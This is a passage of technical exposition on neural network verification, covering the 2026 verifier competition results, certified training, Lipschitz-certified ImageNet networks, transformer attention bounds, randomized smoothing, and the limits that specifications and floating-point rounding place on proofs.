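| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
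| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of all the instances. NeuralSAT lost its place to penalties, most of them on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. It solved 89% of that benchmark but scored nothing because of 86 wrong or unsupported answers. If it had left those questions unanswered, it would have finished third.

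### ACAS Xu in seconds

The competition's benchmarks still include the aircraft networks from the Reluplex experiments. This benchmark covers properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. That makes 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most instances took each of them less than five seconds. In 2017 Reluplex had needed about ten days of computing time for 166 answers and had timed out on five more queries. Faster hardware explains part of the difference, but not all of it. A tool called nnenum, which uses no graphics processor, solved 183 of the instances, although it also gave one wrong or unsupported answer.

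Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks. The encoding was inspired by Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete.

### Robust networks that are hard to certify

The "challenging certified training" benchmark tests complete verifiers on the networks where they are most needed. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three with the usual CNN7 architecture and three with a wider version. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

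| Images and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

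At 2/255, the first network has higher standard and certified accuracy than AD-CERT and the other methods from earlier papers. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the first, but the verifier left one image in seven undecided. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust of the two. At this radius, better training may not raise certified accuracy unless verifiers also improve.

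Kaulen chose ten instances per network for the competition. α,β-CROWN had previously solved four of each ten within 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. On one instance, vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a counterexample that α,β-CROWN had missed.

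### How far a simple method gets

SuperSimple, also by Kaulen, measures how many instances need no branching. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and finally with α-CROWN. If all three fail, it returns "unknown".

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the total. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advantage of the complex verifiers lies mainly in proving that no counterexample exists. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which means that such a benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best tools. It proved no instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, from which the α,β-CROWN team had left out the images that plain CROWN could verify. Any proof there would have had to come from SuperSimple's last step, α-CROWN.

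The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was new and scored within 3% of the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak was also one of the competition's organisers. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and an AI model writes the program. The tool combines most of the methods in this history: interval-style bounds, zonotopes, integer programming, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

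Nobody found a wrong answer from vibecheck in the regular track, but the competition can expose a wrong proof only if somebody has a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this with networks that contain hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. On its 60 instances, vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones, while α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and received one penalty.

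### Network size and input freedom

The benchmarks include networks with up to 138 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to it.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Permitted change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
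| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | radius not given | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | each from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | effect of a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
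| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges set by each property | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped regions of states | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16 has the most parameters by far, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change. Most ReLUs then receive almost the same input for every allowed image, so they are likely to be stable. A proof for one pixel also covers only a tiny part of the box in which every pixel can move, so the 18 proofs don't show that anyone can verify VGG-16 at the radii usual for CIFAR-10.

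Even very small networks can be hard to verify. The drone benchmark's network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its properties. The specifications cover whole regions of the drone's possible states instead of small boxes around known inputs.

The vision transformers, small versions of an architecture now common in AI, are even harder for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the overall winner. The α,β-CROWN team built this benchmark and excluded images with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues include the team's warning that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers, so ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that all its proofs are correct.

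## What the proofs leave out: large models, other changes and rounding errors

Most certified networks classify small images and have at most a few million neurons. On larger networks, the bounds from bound propagation become too loose and take too much memory to compute.

### Why size loosens the bounds

Intervals ignore the relations between neurons, and the resulting errors multiply with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the error with a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If every layer does this to the two values before it, two layers turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range doubles every two layers while the interval quadruples. After 20 layers, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range. Mao and colleagues found that the width of the network also matters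 in random linear networks, though less than depth.

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid much of this error but need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, for 2,048 inputs at once. The weights took up about 4 GB and the whole analysis 26.8 GB. Splitting the computation across two graphics processors halved the memory on each but required intervals for the hidden neurons inside the split parts. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, using these intervals barely changed the output bounds with two layers, but the bounds were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. A second way of splitting left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

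### Lipschitz networks and full-sized photographs

The largest networks with deterministic certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant K rather than bound propagation. This constant limits how fast a function can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most Kd. Suppose the correct class leads every rival by at least m, and no lead changes by more than K per unit of distance. Then no change shorter than m/K can alter the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate requires a single run of the network.

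SortNet applies this idea to the ℓ∞ norm. Most other Lipschitz networks use the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, one colour value can change by up to 36 brightness steps if the others stay fixed. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph, each can change by only about a tenth of a step.

A small enough K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is often larger than necessary. Suppose one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, even though the two layers together leave the input unchanged. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a constant of exactly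 1, and so does any product of them.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet. Its network, LiResNet, has a simplified skip connection. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers. The usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g, which is exact only if the two parts stretch the input in the same direction. In LiResNet, g is a single convolution, so the block is linear and its constant is easy to estimate accurately.

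Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions, but shifts some features by one position to mix neighbouring parts of the image and uses orthogonal matrices for the rest. The table also includes BRONet, a convolutional network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

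| ImageNet network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Increasing model size helped here, unlike in the bound-propagation experiments of 2019. Making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. Making it four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, added less than one percentage point.

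These figures can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results in earlier sections. BRONet certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%, while an IBP network kept 35.4% under attack at that radius. An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ box only if the box fits inside the certified ℓ2 ball. For CIFAR-10, the corners of the box with radius 2/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255 from its centre. BRONet certified 42.5% of images at 108/255, slightly short of that distance, whereas SABR certified 62.6% for the box itself.

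### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head computes a query vector and multiplies it by the key vector of every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

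Attention is difficult for both kinds of deterministic method. Hu and colleagues noted in 2023 that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and the Lipschitz alternatives they tried were not competitive. With bound propagation, the product of query and key is hard to bound tightly, because both can vary. Suppose a token attends to itself and its query and key both equal x, a number between −1 and 1. The score, x², is never negative, but separate bounds on the query and key allow any score from −1 to 1.

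*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that this product makes exact certification NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time, so softmax is not the main obstacle. Ataei also developed a bound that analyses the scores and the weighted average together. The limit on its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. On the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, CROWN's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times as loose. These tests analysed one head at a time, under changes to its input vectors, so they guarantee nothing about the text the whole model produces. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, also proposes tighter linear bounds for the products in attention.

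*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and chooses among 50,257 possible next tokens. It tests whether the model still predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method reported that the prediction would stay the same in 40% of 50 samples. But its bound is an empirical estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, the share rose to 54%, but some of the answers were unsound. A factor of 2 produced no known errors in 150 tests, which supports the method but doesn't prove that its answers are right.

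Strict verification of whole transformers remains limited to far smaller models. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition were hard for α,β-CROWN to verify, although they had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's values, with a simpler operation.

Text raises a further problem, because changes that preserve its meaning don't form a box. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that works around this for two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and handling medical questions. Its designers generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into vectors, and drew the smallest box containing those vectors. The verifier then checks that a small classifier, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons,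 gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the vectors, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

Some researchers pursue a weaker guarantee for large language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a bound can show that an unsafe output is unlikely, but not that it is impossible.

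### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any architecture because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

The certified ℓ2 radius depends on how clear the vote is. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give it as

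r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, the winner has at least 90% of the vote and the runner-up at most 10%, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

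The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the network labels 90% of the copies "cat", the vote falls fastest when the region where it answers "cat" ends at a flat boundary directly in the path of the shift. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. A shift of that length puts the image on the boundary, where the vote is tied.

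The true probabilities are unknown, so p₁ and p₂ are estimated from a finite sample, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. The sample size also limits the radius. If the network gives 1,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p₁ at this error rate is 99.31%, for a radius of about 2.5σ. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, the radius is 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by about half.

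In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1, using 100,000 noisy copies per image. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% in 2022. They used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean up each copy before an existing classifier labelled it, and neither model needed further training.

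Smoothing therefore certified a larger share of images at radius 1 in 2019 than LipNeXt did in 2026 (22.4%). But LipNeXt needs one run per image instead of 100,000, and its certificates have no statistical error. Even an ordinary prediction from a smoothed classifier takes many runs. Smoothing requires so much computation that researchers usually test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images, according to Hu and colleagues.

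One can also convert a smoothing certificate to the ℓ∞ norm by dividing its ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that got leading ℓ∞ results this way. For a photograph with 150,528 values, though, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees the prediction only against changes of up to a third of a brightness step per value.

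### What a certificate means for security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows only that the label stays the same near an input, so an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong label.

Wong and Kolter's screening test provides a partial answer, since it flags every adversarial example within the certified radius. If an altered image still receives a certificate, the attacker must have made a larger change or started from an image that the classifier already got wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker stays within the certified radius, so the dispute is over whether real attackers stay within it.

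Attackers often have no reason to keep their changes within the ball that a certificate covers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a speed limit sign on which someone altered the digit 3, and a street scene in which turning one pixel green made a network read a red traffic light as green. Such attacks change a few values by far more than 8/255. Rotating or shifting an image also moves it outside the usual ball, and certificates for altered inputs don't address theft of the model or backdoors planted during training. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can use them to rule out places to search.

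Much of this criticism concerns the specification, which users can change. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define verification for any conditions on the inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove that a label stays the same when an image is rotated. The competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include one for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its specifications require the prediction to move in a fixed direction as certain sensor readings rise, and others require it to stay within an expected range under stated conditions.

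Another benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the controller, a model of how the system moves and a safety certificate into a single network. The verifier must show that, within a bounded space, every state the certificate accepts is safe and the system never leaves the accepted states. The original ACAS Xu proofs did not include this step.

These proofs depend on how well the model matches the world. In the drone benchmark, a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics stands in for the drone. In another benchmark, a generator network produces sheared handwritten digits, and a proof covers only the images it can produce. Better specifications make the proofs more relevant to safety, but someone still has to check the model's accuracy by other means.

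### Rounding errors and bugs

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven significant digits, so 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input. The verifier's own calculations round as well, which is why Katz and colleagues did not claim that Reluplex was sound in practice.

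Attackers can exploit rounding errors in verifiers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues added neurons that switched a network's behaviour when a trigger pattern appeared. Rounding hid the switch from the integer programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard also exploited rounding, developing a search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims of robustness.

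Interval methods can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, on which the fastest verifiers run. Numerical errors can also affect Lipschitz certificates. LipNeXt's training uses approximate updates and resets its matrices to the nearest orthogonal ones after each pass through the data, but the computer still stores the results as rounded numbers. LiResNet estimates its Lipschitz constants with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early would make the certified radius too large.

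Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a small tolerance, which could make a true property look false. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has an output of at most 1 on [−1, 1], but a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit the input 1.0001, whose output is above 1. One tool could then prove this bound while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

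In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and checked the output. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the result could not count against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible but not necessarily right.

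Ordinary programming errors can do as much damage. A late bug made Agate, a new tool, produce invalid counterexamples, and the organisers recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers. False proofs are harder to detect than invalid counterexamples. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its positive answers are unsound. The results nevertheless list 204 proofs for it and only two wrong or unsupported answers. Many of the 204 properties are probably true, but SobolBox did not prove them.

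SoundnessBench, with its hidden counterexamples, helps to expose faulty verifiers. So does the benchmark based on 3-SAT formulas, which has 50 instances with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers can check every answer. But a perfect score on either benchmark doesn't show that a verifier has no faults.

Researchers can also prove an analyser's rules correct. ProveSound, the system in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, replaces the network with a symbolic one that stands for any part of any network a rule might apply to. An SMT solver can then check the rule once for all architectures. This check covers the mathematics but not the code that implements it, and the paper describes the widely used verification libraries as too large and complex to check this way. Marabou avoids the problem for individual results by producing proofs that can be checked. Ladner and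 colleagues want the competition eventually to require such proofs from every tool.
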